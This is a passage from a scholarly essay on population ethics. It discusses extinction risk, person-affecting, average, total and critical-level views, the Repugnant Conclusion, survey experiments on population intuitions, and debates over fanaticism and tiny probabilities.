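None of this shows whether Parfit was right. Beckstead supports him with a case called Voluntary Extinction, in which everyone decides not to have children. The decision upsets nobody, and everyone alive ends up slightly better off. If extinction were bad only because of its effects on living people, this would be an improvement. Beckstead thinks it would clearly be bad, and that only the loss of the future can explain why.

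The main opposition comes from *person-affecting views*, on which the interests of "extra" people count for less or not at all. Presentism counts everyone who doesn't exist yet as extra, while necessitarianism counts everyone whose existence depends on the choice. The motivation for such views is that if someone says one outcome is worse than another, it seems fair to ask whom it is worse for, and people who are never born can't be worse off. Beckstead concedes that these views also do better in one of his cases, where a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people, which seems better, or pay couples to have ten children they wouldn't otherwise have had.

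On a strict person-affecting view, the majority answer to Parfit's comparison is roughly right, because the first 80% contains four times as many victims as the last 20%. Extinction can still be somewhat worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, because many living people want children, or want humanity to continue, and extinction would prevent both. This explains why it would be wrong for terrorists to sterilise everyone with a virus, but it gives no reason to object to Voluntary Extinction, where people have given up those wishes.

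Hardly anyone thinks it is fine to create a child who will live in unrelieved agony, so most defenders of strict views count bad future lives but ignore good ones. A further problem is that this makes extinction better than a future in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a painful disease that makes their lives not worth living.

A moderate view gives good future lives a reduced weight instead of none. This changes little in Parfit's comparison, because at a weight of 5%, 10^16 future lives still count for as much as 5 × 10^14 present ones, far more than the 4.8 billion needed to decide the comparison. The reduced weight also creates a problem if bad lives keep their full weight, because a mostly happy future can then count as worse than no future. Suppose 95 out of every 100 future people have lives worth +100 and the other five have lives worth −100. The good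 lives contribute 95 × 100 × 0.05 = 475 and the bad ones subtract 500, for a total of −25.

Beckstead concludes that person-affecting views have greater drawbacks than views that count everyone's interests equally, and on extinction he has the stronger case. But his case depends on intuitions about extinction that the surveys suggest the public doesn't fully share. In Schubert and colleagues' American sample, people were close to neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better (4.45 on a seven-point scale).

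### What the future could demand of people alive now

Mogensen asks what would follow for people alive today if extinction really were far worse than anything short of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is as valuable as saving a hundred million lives. If the total view is right and we must always do whatever has the best consequences, anyone who could achieve that cut, or even a far smaller one, by dying would have to do so.

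A natural response is to let people favour themselves. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that each person may give her own interests extra weight. In a simple version, she has to do only what maximises

her own welfare + (1/k) × everyone else's welfare,

where k is greater than 1. A k of 1,000 would let her value her own life as much as the lives of 1,000 strangers. But to excuse her from dying for that tiny reduction in risk, k must be over a hundred million, and the same k applies in ordinary cases. Mogensen shows that, on plausible assumptions, nobody would then have to accept a risk of death of n/k in order to save n people. With k at a hundred million, she could refuse to take a one-in-a-million risk to save a hundred people for certain. Bostrom's larger estimates of the future would need a k above 10^20, which would excuse her from taking a risk much smaller than that of a drive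 to the supermarket in order to save billions. A weight that gives a tolerable answer about extinction gives a monstrous one about rescue.

Another response is that nobody has to do more than her fair share, meaning what she would have to do if everyone else did their part. This works well for global poverty, where each person's burden would be modest if all the rich contributed. It works badly for the future, because the more we can rely on others to do their part, the more valuable the future becomes and the more we may have to do to protect it. If later generations will be reckless, humanity probably won't last long anyway, so preventing extinction now achieves less.

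Economists met the same difficulty when they asked how much a society should save for its descendants. In a simple growth model that Mogensen discusses, the best share of output to save is approximately

(r − δ) / (η × r),

where r is the return on savings, δ is the chance of extinction in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With r at 4%, δ at 0.1% and η at 1, the answer is 97.5%. The model leaves out a lot, and a more realistic one from the 1960s gave figures of up to 50%, which is still more than most people would think reasonable to ask. Raising η to 2 roughly halves the first figure, but it makes the demands on today's rich more extreme. Someone who consumes $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to spare a person on $360 a 1% loss.

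Utilitarians often reply to complaints of this kind that rival theories demand even more, because they let the rich leave poor people to starve. Mogensen had found this reply persuasive, but he thinks it fails here because people who never come to exist bear no burden, whereas people in extreme poverty bear a heavy one if everybody who could help them works on extinction risk instead. This inclines him to find utilitarianism less plausible, all things considered, though he accepts that others will disagree.

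The objection concerns what people are obliged to do and doesn't challenge Parfit's judgement about the outcomes. A survey participant could therefore think that extinction is by far the worst thing that could happen and still rank healthcare first, because she believes the living have a stronger claim on her government. Coleman and colleagues note that their studies did not closely examine moral preferences for existing people. But their participants don't seem to have been trying to avoid large sacrifices. In the first American sample, the median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, more than five times the median estimate of current spending.

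## Comparing populations by size and by quality of life

Someone can think extinction would be a disaster without having any view on how many people the future should contain, or on whether a larger population could make up for its members having worse lives.

### Four views and four plans

The total and average views often imply opposite answers to these questions. A *critical-level* view works like the total view but subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding it up. A new person then improves the world only if her welfare is above that level. *Person-affecting* views, which came up in the debate about extinction, give little or no weight to people who would exist only because of our choice.

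Suppose welfare runs from −100 (the worst life imaginable) to +100 (the best), and any life above 0 is worth living. A thousand people already exist, and we must choose one of four plans.

| Plan | Welfare of the existing 1,000 | Newcomers | Total | Average | Total with a critical level of 30 | Total for existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | none | 70,000 | 70 | 40,000 | **70,000** |
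| B | 60 | 1,000 at 90 | 150,000 | **75** | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| C | 60 | 10,000 at 40 | 460,000 | 41.8 | **130,000** | 60,000 |
| D | 60 | 100,000 at 10 | **1,060,000** | 10.5 | −1,970,000 | 60,000 |

Each view implies that a different plan is best. Under the critical-level view, the best plan also depends on where we set the level. Raising it from 30 to 40 would change the best plan from C to B.

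### The Repugnant Conclusion

Plan D is the best on the total view, even though nearly everyone in it has a life not far above the point where life stops being worth living. Parfit considered the extreme version of this result. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 have twice that total, so the total view implies that the second population is better. It also implies that for any population, however large and well off, there is a better one made up of lives barely worth living. Parfit found this hard to accept and called it the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

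The average and critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they have an ugly implication of their own. Suppose a world has 1,000 people at 60, and we must add either 100 people at 10, whose lives are worth living, or ten people at −100, whose lives are pure agony. With a critical level of 30, adding the 100 people lowers the value of the world by 2,000, while adding the ten lowers it by only 1,300. The average falls to 55.5 in the first case and 58.4 in the second. On both views it is therefore better to add the people in agony, an implication philosophers call the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

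Person-affecting views often rest on what the philosopher John Broome calls the *intuition of neutrality*, that creating a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome pointed out a difficulty. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 50, or the same child with a welfare of 80. If having her at either level is exactly as good as having no child, then having her at 50 must be exactly as good as having her at 80. But 80 is plainly better for her. A defender of neutrality has to say that "neutral" means something looser than "equally good", or that the value of an outcome depends on which other options are available.

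### Why no theory keeps every intuition

A cleverer formula would not solve these problems. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, reaches it in two steps that most people find hard to reject:

1. One million people have a welfare of 100. Raise each of them to 101, and add 99 million people with a welfare of 1. Everyone who was there before is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the world seems better.
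2. Now give all 100 million people a welfare of 3. The same people exist as before, but welfare is now equal and the total has gone up from 200 million to 300 million. This also seems better.

If the second world is better than the first and the third is better than the second, then the third should be better than the first. So a world of a hundred million people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a world of a million whose lives are superb. To avoid this conclusion, we have to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. On the average and critical-level views, step 1 makes the world worse, because it lowers average welfare from 100 to 2 and adds people whose welfare is far below any reasonable critical level.

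In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a more general result, one of several *impossibility theorems* in population ethics. It covers every theory that ranks populations by the welfare of their members. If such a theory meets three modest conditions, it must imply the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or the claim that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size that has more total welfare. One of the conditions is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.

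Any consistent theory will contradict at least one of our ordinary intuitions about populations, and the theorem doesn't show which one to give up. The conflict doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, because Huemer's steps work just as well if we start with ten people and end with a thousand.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Philosophers usually rely on their own intuitions in these arguments. Caviola and colleagues tested other people's intuitions in nine experiments with Americans. Their abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for each experiment add up to 4,776. Of those recruits, 4,191 passed the checks.

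In three of the experiments, participants judged what share of a population must be happy for its existence to be better than its nonexistence. In one of them, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants required about 76% of the inhabitants to be happy. Participants who instead imagined everyone spending part of their life in each state required about 75% of the time to be happy.

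A three-to-one ratio could mean that people give suffering extra moral weight, or only that they think torture is more intense than love. A second experiment therefore introduced the scale from −100 to +100 and varied the intensity of happiness and unhappiness. Participants wanted 72% of people to be happy when both states were extreme and 65% when both were mild. The difference was significant before correction for multiple comparisons but narrowly missed significance afterwards (p = .06). In a third experiment, participants had to accept that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and exactly equal in strength. The average share they wanted to be happy fell to about 62%, and 37% of participants were satisfied with 50% or 51%.

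Perceived intensity therefore seems to explain much of the original result, but not all of it. The most common answer was 51%, so the average of 62% is not typical. Many participants weighed happiness and suffering equally, while others raised the average by asking for much more happiness.

### Adding one person

Caviola and colleagues also asked participants whether adding one person would make the world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Participants who started with an empty world gave an average rating of 5.64 for adding someone at +100 and 2.38 for adding someone at −100. For a world that contained ten billion people at 0, the average ratings were 4.74 and 3.14.

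On average, these participants did not hold the intuition of neutrality. They thought adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. Their judgements also conflict with the *asymmetry*, a position held by many philosophers that combines the intuition of neutrality with the view that creating a miserable person is bad. Caviola and colleagues report that the economist Dean Spears found something similar in a 2019 experiment about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought it relevant both if the child's life would be full of happiness and if it would be full of suffering, while only 15% thought that the suffering alone was relevant.

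The ratings fit neither the total view nor the average view, but fall between them. On the total view, someone at +100 adds the same amount to an empty world as to a full one. On the average view, she raises the full world's average from 0 by only about one hundred-millionth of a point. Participants rated adding her 1.64 points above neutral in the empty world and 0.74 above in the full one, a drop of a little more than half. This pattern matches *variable-value* views, on which each extra happy person counts for less as the population grows. These views therefore resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for very large ones.

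### Totals against averages

Spears had already found a mixture of this kind in 2017. In three experiments, people chose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower average incomes, and they valued both size and income. In another experiment, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. For excellent lives, 46% thought the larger population was better, and for good lives, 35% did. For bad lives, 69% thought the smaller population was better. The average view requires indifference to size, but only 12% were indifferent. Some participants mentioned overpopulation, though, so they may have doubted that "many more" people could all live well.

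Caviola and colleagues tried to rule out such worries by giving their imaginary civilisations several Earth-like planets and plenty of resources. When average happiness was the same, participants preferred larger happy populations and smaller unhappy ones. When total happiness was the same, they preferred the population with the higher average. For example, they favoured 4,000 people at a happiness level of +60 over 6,000 at +40, although both total 240,000.

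In the most informative experiment, size and happiness conflicted: participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level +100 with a larger civilisation whose members were less happy. Half were told to go with their gut reaction and half to think long and hard. A rating below 4 indicates a preference for the smaller, happier civilisation.

| Larger civilisation | Its total, compared with 1,000 people at +100 | Gut reaction | After reflection |
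|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 times as much | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants would give up ten points of happiness for a population a hundred times larger, but not fifty points, even for one a million times larger. Caviola and colleagues suggest that participants had a minimum acceptable average, somewhere above +50, and that no number of extra people could make up for falling below it. If so, participants would also reject the Repugnant Conclusion, in which average welfare is far lower, though none of the experiments tested lives at +1.

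In the last experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a civilisation that contained 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. The larger civilisation has more suffering in total but less per person. Participants had all accepted that lives below 0 are not worth living, but on average they judged the larger civilisation better, even when the extra people were at −90.

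Some of them may not have thought of the choice as adding anyone, because the question described two separate civilisations and asked which would be better if only one could exist. A participant might have imagined being born into one of them at random, in which case a half chance of −10 is better than the certainty of −100. When the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good for new unhappy people to exist if they are less unhappy than the average, participants said it was bad (3.31, where 4 is neutral). About 35% of those who had compared the unhappy civilisations contradicted themselves by following the average in the comparison but rejecting its implication in general terms. Among those who had compared happy civilisations, 27% did the equivalent.

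Telling people to reflect moved their answers towards the total view in both experiments. In the experiment with added people, the shift was clear for happy civilisations (from 3.33 to 3.91) but not statistically significant on its own for unhappy ones (from 2.73 to 3.03), so reflection weakened the strangest judgement somewhat at most. It is also hard to say how much of the shift came from reflection, because participants in that group were told not to follow their first reaction "blindly", which suggests that it is probably wrong, while the others had to answer quickly.

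### Doubts about the experiments

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess these experiments, and Reinstein summarises their comments. Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. He expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between. Someone who calls a new happy person an improvement might change her mind on learning that a series of such improvements ends in the Repugnant Conclusion. No participant faced a choice like the one in Huemer's two steps, so the experiments don't show which step people would give up.

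Bruers also noticed a bias in the questions about mixed populations. They all asked what percentage of people must be happy for the world to be "overall positive", never what percentage must be unhappy for it to be overall negative. A cautious person might want a clear majority before giving either verdict. If people answered 62% to both questions, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike. Such caution would also explain why suffering seemed to count for more than happiness in those experiments but not in the ones about adding a single person.

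The other evaluator, an anonymous experimental economist, asked whether the answers were moral intuitions at all, arguing that nobody has practice in choosing between populations and that the experiments pushed participants into adding and averaging welfare whether or not they think about morality that way. In the experiment with equal totals, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. Those who did still preferred the population with the better average, so miscalculation can't be the whole explanation. The evaluator's objection to averaging participants' responses is harder to answer. With the extra people at ±10, 40% of participants gave the strongest possible answer for the average view and 7% gave the strongest for the total view, so the mean doesn't describe what "people" believe.

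The evaluator accepted that an artificial task distorts comparisons between experimental groups less than it distorts absolute levels. By that standard, we can be fairly confident that people respond to both the size of a population and its average happiness. The ratio of three happy people to one unhappy person is much less certain. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that the ratio could depend heavily on how the question was framed, and that people wanted more happiness when they had to press a button to create the population.

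### Whether to trust intuitions about enormous populations

Broome thinks we should ignore the feeling that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, because nobody can picture ten billion people, let alone trillions, and so our reaction to them is no evidence of their value. Huemer makes the same point and adds that people are bad at seeing how small amounts accumulate. If we picture a trillion barely worthwhile lives as a drab crowd of no particular size, we will underrate them, and we will react the same way to a crowd a thousand times larger.

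The evidence of scope insensitivity from the rescue studies and the table above both support this. Between the table's third and last rows, the larger civilisation becomes 10,000 times as big, but the ratings rise by less than 0.3 points. People may also underrate modest lives. In the same experiment, the researchers excluded 159 of the 622 recruits for misunderstanding what a welfare of 0 meant, including 96 who thought someone at this neutral point would be extremely unhappy. If some readers of Parfit make a similar mistake, they are comparing a happy population with a miserable one.

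However, we would also expect a flat response from people with a minimum acceptable average. Another experiment partly tests this by comparing civilisations with others ten times larger, at three different scales. Ratings above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
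| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Caviola and colleagues concluded that as populations grow, people become less sensitive to the number of happy people but more sensitive to the number of unhappy ones. The ratings for neutral inhabitants suggest a simpler explanation. Participants seem to have disliked very large civilisations whoever lived in them, perhaps because they still imagined overcrowding. If we subtract the neutral ratings, the preference for more happy people shrinks from 0.47 to 0.35 to 0.23, and the preference for fewer unhappy people from 1.61 to 1.42 to 1.16. Both preferences then weaken as populations grow, as Broome and Huemer would predict. The subtraction is rough, because the neutral ratings came from a later task and combined both groups of participants.

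One reply to Broome and Huemer is that the intuition doesn't depend on enormous numbers. Participants preferred 1,000 people at +100 to 100,000 at +50, and 100,000 people would fit in a large stadium. In 2013, the philosopher Theron Pummer defended a related intuition, that no number of people having sore hangnails could be as bad as one person being tortured for two years. He argued that this intuition has decent support even without imagining very large numbers.

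Discarding large-number intuitions selectively is also risky. If our horror at trillions of drab lives is worthless as evidence, so is any feeling that 10^16 future lives must be enormously important. Defenders of the total view can answer that they rely on the principle that equal lives have equal value, not on a feeling about 10^16. But they chose that principle because it fits small cases, and rival principles fit those cases too. If we discard every intuition about large populations, we have to choose between the theories using small cases alone, and Huemer's steps show that our intuitions about those also conflict. The argument from unreliability therefore weakens an objection to the total view but gives little positive reason to accept that view.

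Many specialists now think that the field has paid too much attention to this one objection. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The 29 signatories include Broome, Spears, Beckstead and Tarsney. Some of them think the conclusion is true, others think it would matter little if it were, and others doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement is more impressive because they reached it for different reasons. But a joint statement attracts people who already agree with it, so it doesn't show what population ethicists in general believe.

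### How a large background brings theories together

So far, larger populations have made the total and average views disagree more. Tarsney and Thomas show that larger populations can also bring the two views closer to agreement, if our choice doesn't affect the extra individuals.

The result for the average view takes only a little algebra. Suppose N individuals exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of a. We add n people whose welfare is w. The new average is (Na + nw)/(N + n), and subtracting the old average a gives a change of

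n(w − a)/(N + n).

If N is much larger than n, the denominator of this fraction is almost the same whichever group we add. Ranking the options by their effect on the average then gives the same order as ranking them by n(w − a), the formula for a critical-level view with critical level a. So if the unaffected population is large enough, someone who holds the average view should *choose* as if each new person added a separate amount of value, and adding twice as many people should count about twice as much.

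Most of the individuals who have ever lived are probably non-human animals. Tarsney and Thomas suppose, conservatively, that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any one time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that each lived for ten years. That makes about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. If we count each one in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, treating them all as mice, the figure drops to the equivalent of 2.3 × 10^13 humans, which is still thousands of times the number of people alive today. We don't know the average welfare of these animals, but because most had short lives it may be close to zero, and possibly slightly negative.

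If the mammals' average welfare is exactly zero, including them reverses the average view's ranking of ten billion people at 100 and two trillion people at 1. Without the mammals, the first population's average is a hundred times higher. With the smaller figure for the number of mammals, the average for the whole world is about 0.04 with the ten billion people and 0.08 with the two trillion. The average view then favours the barely worthwhile lives, which is the result that many people adopt the view to avoid.

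A large background population can also make extinction matter far more on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a choice between raising the welfare of ten billion people from 1 to 1.5 and preventing a catastrophe so that 10^17 future people can live at a welfare of 2. If nobody else has ever existed, preventing the catastrophe is only about twice as good as helping the living. If there are also 10^13 background individuals with zero welfare, it is about 4,000 times as good. With 10^20 of them, it is 40 million times as good, which is almost exactly what the matching critical-level view implies. Arguments from astronomical scale can therefore succeed even for someone who rejects the total view.

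Variable-value views converge on a critical-level view in the same way. Several egalitarian theories converge on theories that add up welfare but give extra weight to the worst off. However, at least one way of giving priority to the worst off never becomes a simple sum and produces bizarre rankings when the background population is large.

Someone who holds the average view could object that dead mammals are irrelevant to how we should treat future people, and count only individuals whom her choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it puts people with identical values in conflict. In their example, Anna must create either a person at 0, who will die before Ben makes his own choice, or a person at −1, who will live after it. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Anna creates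 the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and picks the one at 6, for an average of 3 by Anna's count. If she creates the person at −1, Ben must count that person, so he picks the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. Anna therefore creates the worse life to influence Ben, although both of them would have preferred the person at 0 and the three at 5 to this outcome.

The survey questions about imaginary civilisations didn't specify a background population, so participants may have pictured each civilisation on its own. Given the results above, a participant who favoured the civilisation with the better average might still rank real futures much as a critical-level view does, if she averaged over everyone who has ever lived.

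However, the theories don't all reach the same conclusions, because the critical level depends on how well the background population lives. If that population is mostly small mammals, the average view is close to the total view. If it is mostly flourishing alien civilisations, its average welfare could be very high, and on the average view a long human future of ordinary quality would then make the world worse.

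## Tiny chances of enormous benefits

In the population comparisons, each outcome was certain. But anyone who hopes to bring about a vast and happy future has only a chance of succeeding, and that chance may be tiny.

*In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes a hypothetical donor choosing between two organisations. An anti-malaria charity would certainly save a thousand lives with her money. A research group would use it to study a mythical substance, with one chance in a billion billion (10^-18) of creating a future with a billion billion billion (10^27) happy lives. If the research failed, her money would achieve nothing.

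The research has an expected value of 10^-18 × 10^27 = 10^9 lives, a million times the charity's. But even if a billion donors each paid for a separate project with the same odds, the chance that any project succeeded would be about one in a billion. Barrett finds it absurd to prefer the research, and he is probably right that most people would agree.

Bostrom's argument about extinction uses the same multiplication. With his 10^16 future lives at stake, cutting the risk by 10^-13 would match the charity's thousand lives. If the future could hold 10^27 lives, a cut of 10^-24 would be enough. But Barrett's donor creates a tiny chance of something that otherwise wouldn't happen, whereas a small cut in extinction risk adds to the probability of a long future, which may already be fairly high.

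An option that produces value V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, has a higher expected value than a sure v whenever V is greater than v/ε. *Fanaticism* is the claim that, however small ε is and however large v is, some finite V is large enough to make the risky option better than the sure one. It follows from expected value theory together with the total view, because adding happy lives can raise the total without limit. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, points out that the average view has the same implication if a single life could be long and blissful enough.

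The obvious reaction is to blame expected value theory and drop it. However, the *continuum argument* leads to fanaticism without it.

### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After an hour she has accepted 50,000 trades, and she dies that night.

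| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | about 1% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | about one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

The argument needs two premises. One is that each trade is an improvement, since it offers ten times as many years for a tiny loss of probability. The other is transitivity: whenever one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first. Neither premise relies on expected value. Someone who hates risk might demand a million times as many years at each step, but if some number of extra years would always make up for losing a thousandth of the probability, she must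 also prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the first ticket.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of uncertain options must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. A *reckless* theory implies that the whole chain of trades is worth accepting, which is nearly the same as accepting fanaticism. A *timid* theory implies that some trade should be rejected however much the devil increases the payoff. A *non-transitive* theory implies that each trade is worth accepting but the whole chain is not. Someone who follows such a theory could pay a small fee for every trade and then another to get her original ticket back.

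The argument works equally well with lives saved, but it doesn't settle what Barrett's donor should do. If each trade cuts the chance of success by 0.1%, it takes about 41,400 trades to reach her 10^-18 chance. If the prize also grows by the same percentage each time, from a thousand lives to 10^27, each trade adds only about 0.13%. A cautious person could reasonably refuse the first trade. The continuum argument shows that some prize would be large enough, but that prize may be larger than 10^27 lives.

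### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. He distrusts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly, much as Broome and Huemer distrust intuitions about huge populations. Barrett answers that his conviction against fanaticism grows stronger the more he reflects. This is only one philosopher's report, but it means the objection needn't come from a hasty first reaction.

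Wilkinson's more interesting argument is that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences than accepting it. In Barrett's simplified version, five states of the world are equally likely, and the long shot pays off in only one. The background is the number of good lives that exist elsewhere, whatever we choose.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
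| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot + background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the background included, the long shot gives a 20% chance each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 lives, while the sure thing gives a 20% chance each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The long shot is now better according to *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The same construction works for any probability, however tiny, if we add enough states.

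So someone who prefers the sure thing on its own must reverse her preference when she has a certain kind of uncertainty about lives she can't affect. Wilkinson supposes that these lives were in ancient Egypt. Philosophers had long objected that, on the average view, the value of having a child depends on how happy the Egyptians were. Wilkinson's *Egyptology objection* is that opponents of fanaticism have a similar problem, because whether they should take a long shot can depend on how unsure they are about Egypt.

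Wilkinson makes this worse by moving the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to find. The donor could spend years on research that would settle exactly how well life there went. She knows that, whatever she learned, she would judge the long shot no better than the sure thing, yet until she does the research, she must judge the long shot strictly better.

In Wilkinson's version, the background is independent of the bet, so the uncertainty about it has to be enormous. For one family of probability curves, a spread of v/ε is enough, which is 10^21 lives for Barrett's donor. Nobody is that uncertain about Egypt, and Wilkinson concedes that our knowledge of it may limit the problem. But he cites Christian Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for many bets with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of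 success, and probably for some with much smaller chances.

Fanatics also face difficulties, which Barrett illustrates with the *St Petersburg game*. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and if the first heads comes on flip n, the game creates 2^n happy lives. Each possible result adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. With some modest further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer playing the game to getting any finite number of lives for certain, including the number the game actually produces.

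This makes her exploitable. Suppose the prizes are in dollars, and she values each dollar equally. She holds a St Petersburg ticket, and a dealer offers her another that uses a separate coin and pays $1 more for every result. She pays a small fee to switch. The dealer then reveals what the new ticket has won. The prize is finite, so she now prefers her old ticket and will pay any finite amount to get it back. She knew this would happen however the coin landed, so her position is as awkward as that of the donor who puts off studying the Indus Valley.

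Barrett also answers the Egyptology objection with a result by Jeffrey Russell. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. Bet L pays 2 lives if it lands left and a St Petersburg prize of 4, 8, 16 and so on if it lands right. Bet R pays the reverse. The two bets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so stochastic dominance makes them equally good. Now add a background that nobody can affect and that always pays the same as L. L plus the background pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, whereas R plus the background pays 6, 10, 18 and so on with the same probabilities, so adding the background makes R better.

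Fanatics therefore can't escape this kind of dependence either, if they accept stochastic dominance. They have a small advantage, because the problem arises for them only in a game with infinitely many possible results, whereas a table with five columns is enough to show it for their opponents. Barrett thinks this advantage has no practical value, since we can't completely rule out such games in parts of the world that our choices don't affect.

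Fanaticism is harder to accept when the prizes are infinite. With the same modest assumptions, it implies that any chance of infinite value is better than any finite value that is certain. Wilkinson accepts this. In one of his examples, a donor could save a life with mosquito nets or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Such computers might one day sustain infinitely many blissful lives. Barrett objects that a consistent fanatic would have to spend her life looking for slight differences in the chance of infinite value.

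### Putting a ceiling on value

Economists have usually avoided fanaticism by setting an upper limit on value, or on the "utility" an agent assigns to value when making risky choices. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who maximises expected value is reckless if and only if they set no such limit.

A ceiling on value can stop the devil. Suppose N extra years of life have a value of N/(N + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. After six trades, the dying person holds a ticket for a million years that works 99.4% of the time. Those years, if she gets them, have a value of about 0.999001. A seventh trade would multiply her chances by 0.999, so even a prize worth the full 1 would count for only 0.999, and she turns the trade down whatever the devil offers. Six trades is a sensible place to stop, but the ceiling makes her timid, because no extension of a million-year life would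 persuade her to accept a further 0.1% cut in her chances.

A ceiling on value is harder to defend when the benefits go to different people, because saving the last person seems to matter as much as saving the first. Avoiding the negative version of fanaticism also requires a floor on how bad an outcome can be, so that once enough people are suffering, another victim makes almost no difference. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this.

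Barrett's main objection is that a ceiling limits how much large prizes count, even when the odds of getting them are good. Suppose the research has a 90% chance of producing 10^27 lives. If the charity's thousand lives would close more than nine tenths of the remaining gap to the ceiling, the charity is still better. In another example, the donor is almost sure that 10^10 people exist, but there is a 10^-18 chance that she is the only one. She must choose between an option that adds 10^60 lives if the others exist and one that adds a single life if she is alone. If 10^10 lives are close enough to the ceiling, this view implies that she should choose the second option, although she is almost certainly not alone.

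Both results occur only if value flattens out very quickly. On the curve N/(N + 1,000), with N now counting people, adding the 10^60 lives is much better, so these examples rule out only some ceilings. The dependence on remote events is harder to avoid, because on a standard ceiling view, saving a life is worth less when many good lives exist elsewhere. Barrett notes that some more complicated versions avoid this.

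### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The other traditional reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000, and the mathematician Condorcet put it at one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested one in two quadrillion (about 5 × 10^-16). Any of these thresholds would let Barrett's donor ignore the research.

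One version of the rule, *tail discounting*, ignores a very high value if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and treats very low values in the same way. We can't simply ignore every improbable outcome, because all outcomes are improbable when described in enough detail, including each exact way in which the charity might save a thousand people.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does, and her research would raise this chance to 1% plus 10^-18. That total is well above the threshold, so tail discounting no longer excludes those lives, and the research is again the better choice. Bostrom's argument still holds for the same reason if humanity already has a fair chance of a long future. Someone can reject fanaticism and still think that tiny reductions in extinction risk are worth more than saving thousands of people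 now.

Barrett leans towards *difference-making discounting*, which applies the threshold to the difference an action makes. This lets his donor ignore the research regardless of what would happen without a donation. The 10^-8 reduction in extinction risk in Bostrom's argument is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but far above Monton's, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal to the argument.

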